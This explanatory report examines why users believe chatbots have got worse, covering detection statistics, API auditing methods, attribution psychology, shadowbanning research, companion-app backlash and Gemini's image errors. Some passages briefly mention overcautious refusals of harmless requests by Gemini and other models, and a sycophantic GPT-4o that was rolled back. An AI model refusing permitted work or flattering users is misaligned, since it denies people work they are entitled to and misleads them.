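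Nobody showed that any of this made ChatGPT worse at facts. Futurism's other examples include ChatGPT responding erratically when asked for a seahorse emoji and inventing legal cases. Chatbots made mistakes like these long before September, and the mistakes have no obvious connection to suicide prevention. One Reddit user attributed a change "within the last week" to a lawsuit in that week's headlines, but the lawsuit doesn't show that the product had changed. The question about the arm is harder to dismiss, because the router might have classified a health worry as sensitive and sent it to another model. We can't tell without a record of which model replied.

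The safety explanation was therefore plausible but untested. To test it, someone would have had to ask ChatGPT the same factual questions before and after the changes.

### When the judges change

People may also complain more about a model that hasn't changed, because they come to expect more. Willison suggested something like this during the 2023 dispute over GPT-4, and Axios later raised it about Claude. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested the idea with 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Among pairs of models whose versions were fixed, the share of votes in which people rated both answers bad rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024.

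As far as the researchers could track voters by network address, the same people became harsher over time. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Yet in 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner, which suggests that people could still tell good answers from bad ones but wanted better answers from both models.

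This could explain steady complaints about almost any chatbot, but it is too slow to explain a sudden jump like the one on August 29, 2025. A sharp rise in complaints within a few days is therefore better evidence of a real fault than a gradual rise.

### How many trials it takes

The simplest way to check for a decline is to give the model the same tasks before and after the suspected change. The difficulty is that it takes a lot of them. Suppose Claude used to complete 80% of a developer's tasks and now completes 75%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of trials needed in each group is approximately:

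(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the fall. Detecting a fall half as large therefore takes roughly four times as many trials.

Most people judge a chatbot on too few tasks to detect a small decline reliably. Suppose a model's failure rate rises from 20% to 25%. A developer who gives it ten tasks would see at least four failures about 12% of the time before the decline and about 22% of the time after it. Among 100,000 such developers, roughly 12,000 would see that many failures even if the model had not changed, which is enough to produce a lot of complaints online. A real decline would nearly double the complaints, but no individual developer could tell from ten tasks whether the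 model had become worse.

The same formula helps explain why Anthropic's tests missed so much. If the 3% drop from the system prompt meant a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it would take about 2,900 trials in each group. The routing bug was harder to detect. Even if all of the 0.8% of requests it misrouted had failed, an 80% success rate would have fallen only to about 79.4%, which would take about 62,000 trials in each group to detect.

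Public trackers face the same limits. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that gives Claude Code 50 tasks a day. A single day's result must change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the result for a week's 350 tasks by about 4.8. A real fall of five points would cross the weekly threshold only a little more than half the time. Still, repeated testing is much better than a single test at launch, and *GardenBench* (2026) argues for evaluating models every day for this reason.

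Using the same tasks both times can reduce the number needed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend looking only at tasks where the two results differ, because a task that the model passes both times or fails both times doesn't show whether it has declined. The researchers say that 10% of results typically change when a company modifies a model to run more cheaply. If 7.5% of tasks go from pass to fail and 2.5% go from fail to pass, the success rate has fallen by five points, and about 310 tasks would be enough to detect the drop.

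The saving depends on the model being fairly consistent. If its results on the two runs were unrelated, 35% of tasks would change and the developer would need about 1,090 again. Long programming jobs probably fall in between.

### Comparing the answers themselves

Pass rates leave out most of the information in a model's answers. Researchers have developed tests that compare the text directly, mainly to catch companies that advertise one model and serve another. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two sets of answers, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the API. In the version *DiFR* (2025) describes, the tester counts the positions at which pairs of answers differ. If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, answers from different sets should differ about as much as answers from the same set.

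*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one API answer per prompt, which keeps the cost down. The tester generates many answers, typically 100, from a copy of the model on their own computer and ranks the API's answer among them. If the API uses the same model, every rank is equally likely. If its answers keep ranking near one end, the API differs from the copy in some way. Because the tester must be able to run the model, the test works for openly available models but not for Claude or ChatGPT.

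*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to detect when a model has changed. At the lowest randomness setting, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. On a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, so the first token varies. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The researchers send random prompts three times each, keep the ones that produce different first tokens, and try them again later to see whether the tie has broken. They ran the method on 131 API services from 34 providers, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that needs only the model's output.

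All of these methods detect a difference, but they don't show whether the model got worse or what caused the difference. A safety update, a cheaper version of the model and a new compiler could all trigger the same alarm. *API-TAIL* and *CertClaim* (2026) both warn that testing against a single reference setup can make an honest provider's settings look like a substituted model. Like a Reddit user, an auditor can therefore notice a real difference and wrongly assume the worst explanation.

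Checking a handful of prompts would probably also have missed a bug that affected 0.8% of requests. A clean result applies only to the prompts that were tried. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) gives this caution about its own tests of companies that resell access to well-known models.

### Finding the component at fault

Once a tester knows that something has changed, the next step is to check which model answered. The fallbacks in Fable 5's test scores show how misleading it can be to skip this check. Claude Code also hands some subtasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. InfoQ reports that users could see this only in detailed logs, so a user could have blamed Opus for a mistake that Haiku made.

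A relay, a company that passes customers' requests on to a model's API, may use the right model but with less reasoning than the customer paid for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a test for this. The tester sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the reasoning effort they paid for and once at a lower setting. If the relay secretly reduces the paid setting to match the lower one, each answer is equally likely to be better, and the paid setting would win seven times in a row less than 1% of the time. The puzzles need answers a computer can check, such as a winning first move in Nim, a game in which players take stones from heaps.

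The method could certify 20 of the 27 models the researchers tried, in one case with only 14 requests. When they audited seven commercial relays, six failed certification on at least one model. Some had lowered the effort and others had raised it, which can increase the bill for customers who pay by the token. This is evidence of hidden effort changes by resellers, not by model developers. The test wouldn't have flagged Anthropic's March change, because changing the default doesn't stop the service from applying a setting that the customer chooses.

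The most direct way to find a cause is to switch off one component and leave everything else alone. Anthropic did this in April when it removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt one at a time. The same approach would work for several of the explanations that users proposed:

| Suspected cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | The same tasks at medium and high effort | The decline disappears at high effort |
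| Caching bug | A fresh session and one left idle for over an hour | Only the idle session becomes forgetful |
| System prompt | The same tasks with and without the new line | Results recover without it |
| Rationing at busy times | The same tasks at peak and quiet hours, with settings fixed | Results are worse only at peak hours |
| Safety routing | The same question in neutral and emotional wording, with the model logged | A different model answers the emotional version, and does worse |

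Users could run the first two comparisons themselves, and the fourth if they had enough usage left. They could also send the same tasks to the API at the same effort level. In spring 2026, that test would have pointed to Claude Code rather than the model, because none of the three changes affected the API. Usually only the company can remove a line from its system prompt or turn off its router.

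## How users settle on a cause, and how the explanation spreads

Most chatbot users can't switch off one component at a time to find a fault, so they have to infer the cause from what they can see, such as when the problem began, whether it keeps happening and what other people report. Their ideas about what the company wants also influence their conclusions.

### How people infer a cause

The psychologist Harold Kelley described this kind of reasoning in the 1960s and 1970s. According to his covariation theory, people attribute an effect to whichever possible cause is present when the effect occurs and absent when it doesn't. They consider whether other people have the same experience (consensus), whether the effect occurs only with this particular thing (distinctiveness), and whether it occurs every time (consistency).

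Suppose a pharmacy lecturer asks a chatbot every Monday for ten quiz questions about drug overdoses, and one Monday it refuses. She can check consistency by trying again later, distinctiveness by trying other chatbots, and consensus by asking colleagues to make the same request.

| What she finds | Where the theory predicts she will put the cause | What could really be responsible |
|---|---|---|
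| It refuses every time, colleagues get refusals too, and other chatbots help | The chatbot | A new filter, a retrained model or a changed system prompt |
| It refuses every time, but colleagues get their quizzes, and other chatbots refuse her too | Herself or her request | A phrase that several companies' filters flag |
| It refuses once, then helps | The circumstances that day | Chance, a brief bug or a test version |

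Even with the first result, she can trace the problem only to the chatbot, and she can't identify which of the three possible causes is responsible by running more checks of the same kind.

The lecturer may then consider what happened just before the refusal. She may suspect cost cutting if the company raised its prices on Friday, or the lawyers if a lawsuit over a chatbot user's death was in the news that weekend. Both events came just before the refusal, so she can't use timing to decide between them. Kelley recognised that people often know of several causes that would each be enough to produce an effect. Once she has settled on one, she has little reason to look for another.

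The motives users assume also affect which cause they settle on. The psychologist Bertram Malle criticised Kelley's theory in 1999 for not separating deliberate acts from accidents. People explain a deliberate act by what someone wanted and believed, and an accident by whatever brought it about. If the lecturer assumes the company meant to refuse her, she will ask what it stood to gain, and a filter error may not occur to her. This may be one reason users suspected cost cutting when ChatGPT's router switched models.

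In *The How and What of Why*, McArthur (1972) tested Kelley's theory with a questionnaire about 16 things that other people had supposedly felt, achieved, thought or done. Most participants also read whether consensus, distinctiveness and consistency were high or low in each case before choosing a cause. The lecturer has to gather that information herself, and much of it may be misleading.

### When users can't see what made the decision

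Suppose a lecturer types "Write a quiz on how much paracetamol it takes to kill someone" and is refused. A colleague then types "Write ten exam questions on paracetamol toxicity" and gets a quiz. Both think they made the same request, but a safety classifier could score the two sentences very differently. Because her colleague got a quiz, the lecturer may wrongly conclude that the company has flagged her account.

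Users who enter identical wording can still get different results if the company is testing changes on some of them. In June 2024, users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, complained that the characters had become curt, repetitive and forgetful. The company told 404 Media, for *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’*, that it had made no major changes but that some users might have encountered a test version. If so, users could have given different but accurate reports, as they did during Claude's server bugs in 2025.

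Some of these users blamed the app's filter, which blocks pornographic content. One said it kept getting in the way even though they didn't use the app for "spicy things", and that their Street Fighter character would no longer fight. A filter could explain that, but it is a poor explanation for another user's complaint that characters remembered only the last message or two. The memory problem sounds more like a change to the model or to how much of the conversation it received.

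Asking a chatbot why it refused is unreliable, like asking it which model is active, because a filter outside the model may have made the decision. Researchers can also trust such answers too much. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025), a study of a single case, argues against a simple keyword filter partly because the model sometimes acknowledged that its refusals were inconsistent with what it could do elsewhere. But a model can produce such an admission without access to the cause. The study's better argument is that reworded questions drew similar refusals, which a list of forbidden words would not easily explain. However, a classifier trained on examples could also catch reworded questions, so this doesn't show that the model itself was refusing.

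Online forums distort consensus differently, because users who don't have a problem have no reason to post. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, meet an unexpected refusal in an ordinary week. If 2% of those people post about it, there will be 100 complaints. A lecturer who searches the forum finds 100 people with her problem and may conclude that everyone has it. If a new filter doubled the refusals, there might be 200 complaints, but she would need to know the usual number to recognise the increase.

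### What research on shadowbanning found

Social media users have faced a similar puzzle for years with shadowbanning, in which a platform secretly limits how many people see someone's posts. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) explains that platform owners do this when they expect people to get around an open ban, such as by creating a new account. Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding Fable 5's limits on AI development.

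A person whose post gets few views can't easily tell whether the platform suppressed it or people just didn't like it. In a representative US survey from 2022, users most often diagnosed their own shadowban by a drop in engagement, such as likes or views (44%). Another 42% checked whether their posts were visible from a second account. A researcher quoted in Built In's *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?* found that some people suspected other users of sabotaging them by reporting their posts, while others were baffled.

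Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, report the survey figures and show how badly such comparisons can mislead. They followed 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three political topics from April 3 to 28, 2026. They recorded each video's views every hour and adjusted them for the account's follower count, collecting 556,946 observations.

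When Ibrahim and Girmay pooled all the hourly counts, one side seemed to get less reach, and the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But the median video appeared 99 times in the data, with nearly the same count each hour. Treating those counts as independent is like weighing one person 99 times and recording the results as 99 people. When they used one value per account, the gap disappeared on every topic.

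The groups also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The side that looked suppressed had larger accounts, and its posts about Israel and Palestine were mostly in Arabic. TikTok shows most videos to people who don't follow the creator, so dividing views by a large follower count can make a popular account's reach look low.

The one clear difference Ibrahim and Girmay found was that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more reactions per view than videos from the opposing sides. Fans who react strongly may also be quick to suspect suppression when a video does badly, though the study didn't test this. The results make moderate or large suppression unlikely for these accounts, but they don't rule out a small effect or the suppression of individual videos. The researchers chose the accounts by hand and had too few videos about US immigration enforcement to draw a conclusion about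 it.

TikTok users had raised the same suspicion in January 2026. The timing seemed to support it because a new group of US owners, some with ties to President Trump, had just taken over. Within days, creators saw zero views on some videos, and users accused the company of censoring criticism of Trump. TikTok blamed a power outage at a data centre, according to the Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026). A display fault would explain the zeros, but it wouldn't rule out interference with political videos. Ibrahim and Girmay's data can't settle this because they started collecting it in April.

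On Twitter, the evidence gave more support to users' suspicions of shadowbanning. The company denied the practice and in 2018 attributed some restrictions to bugs. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, checked more than 2.5 million profiles for hidden tweets or absence from search results or suggestions. These checks confirm reduced visibility directly rather than inferring it from a drop in likes. Around randomly chosen users, 2.34% of profiles had some restriction, compared with 0.50% around members of the French parliament. In the random group, about 17% of a restricted user's contacts were also restricted, compared with only 2% of an unrestricted user's contacts.

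Le Merrer and colleagues concluded that a bug striking users at random was very unlikely to produce this pattern. The users who suspected hidden restrictions were right that they existed, but the study couldn't establish whether Twitter had intended them, because a faulty spam filter could also hit clusters of similar users who talk to one another.

Companies' denials of shadowbanning often depend on what the word means. In 2020 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that "Shadowbanning is not a thing" (quoted in *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*). According to The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?*, platforms usually deny it in the narrow sense the word had in 2001, although most admit to reducing the visibility of some content. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, names YouTube and Facebook as the companies that have acknowledged this most clearly. A chatbot company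 that changes a filter can create the same confusion by saying that the model hasn't changed.

*Shadowbanning is not a thing*, an article based partly on interviews with 17 Instagram influencers, uses the term "black box gaslighting" for denials that exploit a platform's authority to make users doubt what they know about its algorithms. The concept may explain why a denial can increase suspicion, but 17 interviews can't show how often that happens. Some denials are true, and users who can't inspect the system can't easily tell which.

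### What companion users believed

Users of Replika, an app for creating an AI friend or partner, called what happened after updates "post-update blues". Ma, Mei and Su (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents*, analysed 120 randomly selected posts from Replika's Reddit forum, with 2,917 comments from 462 users. After an update, a companion might talk differently, forget things or seem emotionally distant for a few hours to a couple of months. One user's explanation was that the AI was working out how to handle new data. The usual advice was to keep talking to the companion and rate its replies up or down until it recovered.

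These users were probably right that updates caused the change, but it is harder to tell whether their remedy worked. If companions usually improve after a few weeks anyway, whatever someone was doing at the time will seem to have helped. Testing the advice would require comparing users who followed it with users who left their companions alone.

In February 2023, a safety fix changed how Replika's companions behaved. On February 3, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. It threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without telling them. Companions that had previously joined in now replied, "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From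 an App Update at Replika AI*, note that users were reportedly unsure why the change had happened or how long it would last. Anyone who mistook it for the usual, temporary "post-update blues" might have kept rating replies and waited for their companion to recover, but that was unlikely to undo a deliberate restriction.

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The same period of 2022 showed no similar shift towards negative posts, so the change probably wasn't seasonal. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 of the 100 specifically mentioned losing it altogether.

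These figures measure how people felt about the change, but not why they thought the company had made it. Free users also reported that their companions' personalities had changed, although only subscribers had access to erotic role play. The new restrictions may have affected other conversations too, or people who had read about the change may have started noticing it in their own companions. In late March, Replika let users who had joined before February restore the earlier version.

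*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) adds evidence of how companion users explained such changes. It covers 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people described their own romances with AI. The researchers selected these from 1.38 million posts, keeping only the clearest accounts of a relationship. Over time, the posts became less about intimacy and more about platform rules, technical problems and consequences in real life. The shift may reflect new people joining the forums as much as a change in what existing users thought.

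*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum whose members mostly use ChatGPT, as well as 13 interviews and a survey. The survey drew 502 responses, but the researchers kept only 43 after removing spam and poor-quality answers. About a third of the forum discussion concerned model changes or ways of coping with them.

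Three of the 13 interviewees thought that AI companies had added guardrails (limits on what a chatbot will say) to protect themselves from liability rather than to keep users safe. Companies do have reason to worry about lawsuits, so liability is plausibly part of the explanation. But in OpenAI's own tests, its October 2025 update improved replies to people in distress, so liability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. These interviews don't show how common the belief is.

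Many participants also thought the company was acting on their companion from outside. One said the company refused "to let him speak". This describes a filter reasonably well, since a filter can block an answer without changing the model. It describes the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 less well, because OpenAI had replaced the model, so the old companion was no longer there behind the guardrails. Some participants liked the result, and one said their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

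Forum members shared remedies along with their theories. Some rewrote their custom instructions, and others moved the companion to another company's chatbot. They got ideas from one another and from the companions. When a remedy seems to work, people may become more confident in the explanation behind it. But moving to another chatbot changes the model, the filters and the system prompt at once, so an improvement doesn't show which one caused the problem.

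### Google's Gemini images and the "woke AI" order

In February 2024, one explanation for the failures of Google's Gemini app spread far beyond its users. The app had recently started generating images of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes outrage over images of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to depict white people. Some users accused Gemini of "anti-white bias", according to Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*.

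Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. On February 23, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He explained that Google had tuned the tool to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures of real people. Michigan Public (2024) reports that creating diverse images was part of the same process. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want people of just one ethnicity.

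Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* summarises two faults that Raghavan described. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but did not allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, so it could vary the race of German soldiers in 1943 as it would for present-day football players. The model had also become "way more cautious" than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

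The tuning for diversity counts as a safety fix here because Google made it partly to prevent harm. An image generator that shows every doctor as a white man can reinforce a stereotype and leave other people out. Google also wanted to improve the product so that it would "work well for everyone". Calling the change a safety fix doesn't mean it was well designed.

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that blamed ideology for failures like these. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies affecting AI. It says that one AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures because its training prioritized DEI "at the cost of accuracy". The text in the Federal Register (2025) also describes a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's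 achievements but made them for people of other races. The order names no company, but both examples closely match the complaints about Gemini.

| | Google's explanation | The executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate historical images | Tuning for diversity lacked exceptions | Training put DEI ahead of accuracy |
| Refused images of white people | The model was too cautious, and Google did not mean to exclude any group | An example of ideological bias |
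| Remedy | New product guidelines, launch procedures and tests | New rules for the AI models that federal agencies buy |

Google and the White House agree that the images were inaccurate and that deliberate efforts to increase diversity caused them. Users who blamed those efforts therefore didn't misjudge the cause. Google and the White House disagree about intent. Google says it didn't foresee the cases where diversity made no sense, while the White House says developers put an ideology ahead of the truth.

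The historical images fit Google's account well. A company that wanted to promote diversity had little to gain from images of Black Nazis, which offended people across the political spectrum. Google's explanation of the refusals is less complete. If Gemini had only become too cautious, we would expect it to refuse similar requests about any race. If it refused only the requests about white people, something besides general caution must have caused the difference. Gemini might have learned to associate requests for images of only white people with racist content, which would be a safety error, but not a racially neutral one. This is a guess, and Google published no tests with its explanation that could confirm it.

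Users who changed only the race in a request were making a much better comparison than the lecturer and her colleague. With enough repeated requests, they could have shown that Gemini treated groups differently. But they would have needed Google's training instructions or internal discussions to discover whether the difference came from ideology, excessive caution or an oversight.

The order applies the explanation to AI in general. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* summarises the order's two principles for language models bought by federal agencies: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers. If Google is right that Gemini's historical errors were an unintended side effect, this rule wouldn't have prevented them. A test for historical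 accuracy would have been more likely to catch them.

### Effects on trust and understanding

There is little direct evidence of how these explanations affect what the public believes. The executive order shows that one of them reached the US government, but not how many people accepted it or trusted AI less as a result.

During the TikTok dispute, the research firm Sensor Tower found that people deleted the app 130% more often from January 22 to 26 than in the previous 30 days. Daily users still rose by 2%, so the suspicion may have driven some people away, but it had little effect on overall use in those five days. An analyst at the research firm Emarketer told the Associated Press that many users might leave if they felt that TikTok was suppressing content, whether or not it was, but she also warned that "what users say and do is often different".

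On the Replika forums, posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 before the February 2023 change to 321 afterwards. This shows that many forum members were unhappy with the company, but not how many of them got a refund or stopped using the app.

*The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that people can't follow a social media platform's rules or challenge its mistakes if they don't know that it has limited their posts. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot user who gets a weakened answer without being told. This ethical argument concerns what companies owe people, not whether hidden limits have reduced public trust.

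The experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that trust and understanding may be hard to separate. The way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in people's judgments of what it should do, while the user's intentions explained only 0.04%. People who felt a reply complied with the request also tended to rate it as more transparent. A user who calls a refusal opaque may therefore be objecting partly to the refusal itself. Researchers could measure understanding separately by showing people refusals with known causes and asking them what went wrong.

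## What complaint data and changelogs show together

A single complaint can show that a user blamed the wrong thing, but measuring how often this happens would require a large set of complaints and a dated record of what companies changed. Three studies from 2026 provide the complaints. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied one Reddit forum in depth, while Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared forums about nine companies' models. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed eight months of the campaign to keep GPT-4o and collected about 40 times as many posts as Lai's study of the campaign's first days.

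### How the researchers labelled the posts

| Study | Posts | Period | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 137,154 from r/ChatGPT | December 2022 to November 2025 | Topics, such as missing conversations or a recent drop in quality |
| Rahimzadeh and colleagues | 668,063 from 20 Reddit forums | October 2022 to December 2025 | Feeling towards a model, and themes such as pricing |
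| Wu | 61,846 from X with the hashtag #keep4o | August 2025 to March 2026 | Main theme, reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and demands |

All three studies used language models for labelling. Dai and colleagues first used software to find 128 features that recurred across posts. They dropped 42, mostly for being too general or for concerning images and product releases. They then had GPT-4.1 mini check each post three times for the remaining 86 and used the majority result. Two other ways of grouping the posts produced largely the same features.

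Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared their model's positive, neutral and negative labels with the judgments of three people on 150 posts. The people judged 42 posts negative. The model labeled 40 of those negative, but also 11 others, so the study may somewhat overstate how negative Reddit is. A measured change between two periods is more trustworthy, provided the model makes the same mistakes in both.

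The researchers' theme labels are less reliable. They split the posts into 365 batches and checked each post only against themes that had come up in its own batch. A complaint about censorship could therefore go without the censorship label if that theme hadn't come up in its batch, and a theme can seem to grow or shrink for the same reason.

Wu labeled posts with GPT-4o mini and has so far tested only the labels for users' reasons, on 200 posts. One person's labels agreed moderately to well with the majority label from five models (Cohen's kappa of 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main reasons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Wu's figures for themes and demands are more provisional.

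None of these samples represents chatbot users in general. Wu's sample, like Lai's, is biased towards GPT-4o's supporters, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and educated. The two Reddit studies also overlap heavily, since r/ChatGPT supplied 85.8% of the posts that Rahimzadeh and colleagues used to judge OpenAI's models, so any agreement between them partly reflects the same posts. Both studies also leave out deleted and removed posts, which made up about a fifth of what Rahimzadeh and colleagues first collected. If moderators removed repetitive complaints during a backlash, the remaining posts would understate the backlash.

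Other kinds of complaint could fill some of the gaps. Rahimzadeh and colleagues cite Alabduljabbar's 2024 study of app store reviews. Reviews have a date and a star rating, but a company can change the model on its servers without updating the app, so the app's version number wouldn't identify the model. Issues that developers file on GitHub, a site for sharing code, are more promising because they often include logs and steps to reproduce the fault. Complaints to regulators are more likely to concern money or serious harm, since few people would report a chatbot's tone.

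### GPT-5's release in the data

Between August 7 and 14, 2025, the week after GPT-5 came out, 27.2% of posts on r/ChatGPT had at least one of three complaint labels. Dai and colleagues found frustration with a product version in 12.2% of posts, dissatisfaction over losing GPT-4o and control of the model in 11.3%, and missing conversations in 7.6%. Some posts had more than one label. The 27.2% covers more than complaints about GPT-5's answers, because missing conversations may have nothing to do with the model.

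At least 406 of these 1,332 complaints (30.5%) involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT. Of those, 164 were labelled as therapy or companionship. The researchers found the other 242 by splitting two of the complaint labels into narrower categories. In 73 of the 242, people described grief or emotional loss over missing conversations. In the other 169, they either criticised emotional limits placed on the models or told stories of companion-like relationships.

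OpenAI's usage study had found that only about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social or emotional issues. Dai and colleagues take the gap as some evidence of how strongly the change affected these users. That is reasonable, but posts and messages are different units. Someone might send ChatGPT a hundred messages about work and then post on Reddit about the one conversation they miss.

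Rahimzadeh and colleagues looked at a longer period, comparing the 46 days before the release with the 46 days from release day onwards. The share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5. The negative share had already been growing by about 0.12 points a week, but that trend would account for less than one of the 10.3 points. Chance is also a very unlikely explanation, although the test treats every post as independent and some people post repeatedly.

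People attached to ChatGPT as a companion were especially likely to report that it had got worse. The label for a recent decline in quality appeared on 6.6% of companion posts, compared with 3.0% of all posts and 1.0% of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy. Dai and colleagues suggest that companion users are more sensitive to model updates. But the labels may exaggerate the difference. In one of their example companion posts, a user asks whether OpenAI's model o1 has a different personality from GPT-4o, and a post like that could easily be labelled as both companionship and decline. Therapy posts were also far more likely to describe ChatGPT helping someone (20%, against 4.9% of companion posts), which leaves a smaller share that could be complaints.

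Complaints about restrictions are much older than GPT-5. Censorship or content policy came up in 5.9% of r/ChatGPT posts in January 2023 and 5.4% in November 2025, with no statistically significant trend. Researchers can use these figures as a baseline for judging complaints that follow a safety fix.

### Why a release date doesn't identify the cause

Dai and colleagues link topics to releases by looking for changes of slope. They model the share of posts about a topic on day *t* as:

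share(*t*) = *b* + Σ *g*ⱼ × max(0, *t* − *d*ⱼ)

Here *b* is the starting share, *d*ⱼ is the date of release *j*, and *g*ⱼ is how much the slope changes on that date. Before the release, max(0, *t* − *d*ⱼ) is zero, so the release has no effect. If 0.6% of posts are about therapy until a release, and the share then climbs by 0.1 percentage points a month, the model would fit a *g* of 0.1 percentage points a month at that release. To guard against flukes, the researchers refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the posts and kept a date only if it appeared in at least half of the refits.

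With this method, both therapy and companion posts began to rise faster at GPT-4o's release on May 13, 2024. But the model can place a change only on one of twelve dates the researchers chose in advance, and the next date after May 13 was July 30. OpenAI had also introduced a memory feature in April 2024, which could plausibly have made people feel closer to ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues say they make no formal causal claims.

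All twelve dates mark major product releases, not separate safety fixes. The last is GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025. If complaints about safety routing had started climbing in late September, the model could only have linked the rise to GPT-5 or missed it. Adding October 3, when OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to distress, would help only a little. The public dispute over routing had begun about a week earlier, and the researchers smooth their data over 30 days, so the effects of the two events would be hard to separate.

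The before-and-after windows used by Rahimzadeh and colleagues have a similar problem. GPT-4.1 and o3 came out days apart in April 2025, so their windows nearly coincide, and both include OpenAI's rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o. Negative posts fell by 2.5 points around one release and 1.6 around the other. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute these drops to the new models, but some of the change could be relief at the rollback.

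For GPT-5, the window ended on September 21, so the 10.3-point rise in negative posts can't include the later anger over routing. It does include reactions to several events on and soon after August 7, when OpenAI launched a new model trained to flatter less, took GPT-4o away from most users, and had a fault in the system that chose between models. The rise alone can't show how much each of these contributed.

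GPT-5.1 came out in mid-November, so its "before" window covers the weeks when users were angry about routing. Negative posts fell by 4.3 points after the release, either because people liked GPT-5.1 or perhaps because the earlier protest had died down. The themes don't show which explanation is right. "Perceived Limitations & Censorship" fell by 10.6 points, while the similar-sounding "Moderation Restriction Frustration" rose by 3.5. The first theme also covers posts about reduced capabilities, so people who think ChatGPT has become stupid can get the same label as people who think its filter has become stricter. Studying misattribution requires telling those two beliefs apart.

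Researchers can also misread the cause of a complaint. After Claude 4.1's release in August 2025, negative posts about Anthropic's models rose by 6.4 points. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute most of this rise to a performance bug and new weekly usage limits. Anthropic announced the limits about two weeks before the release and imposed them about three weeks after it. Before the release, people complained about the limits as a pricing policy. Afterwards, the limits were interrupting their work, and many of the complaints shifted to themes such as "Inconsistent Behavior Frustration". Someone who saw only that theme growing might conclude that the model had become erratic.

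The people posting can change as well. Posts about DeepSeek's models went from 119 in the 25 days before R1's release to 2,253 in the 25 days after, and the share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points. Many of the newcomers complained that they couldn't get the service to work, which doesn't show that earlier users had changed their minds.

A gradual rollout can help researchers separate the effects of a release from those of other events in the news. In its release note for GPT-5, reproduced by devicebase (2025), OpenAI said the model was "slowly rolling out" and would reach business and education accounts later. If posts recorded when each person got GPT-5, researchers could compare people who had it with people who didn't yet, on the same day. This comparison still wouldn't separate the effects of the safety training from those of the rest of GPT-5, because users got both at once.

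A company can isolate the effect of a safety fix only by releasing it alone or giving it to only some users. Anthropic came close to releasing one alone in July 2026, when it added a stricter cybersecurity filter to Fable 5 without changing the underlying model, but both Reddit datasets end in 2025, so they include no complaints about that filter.

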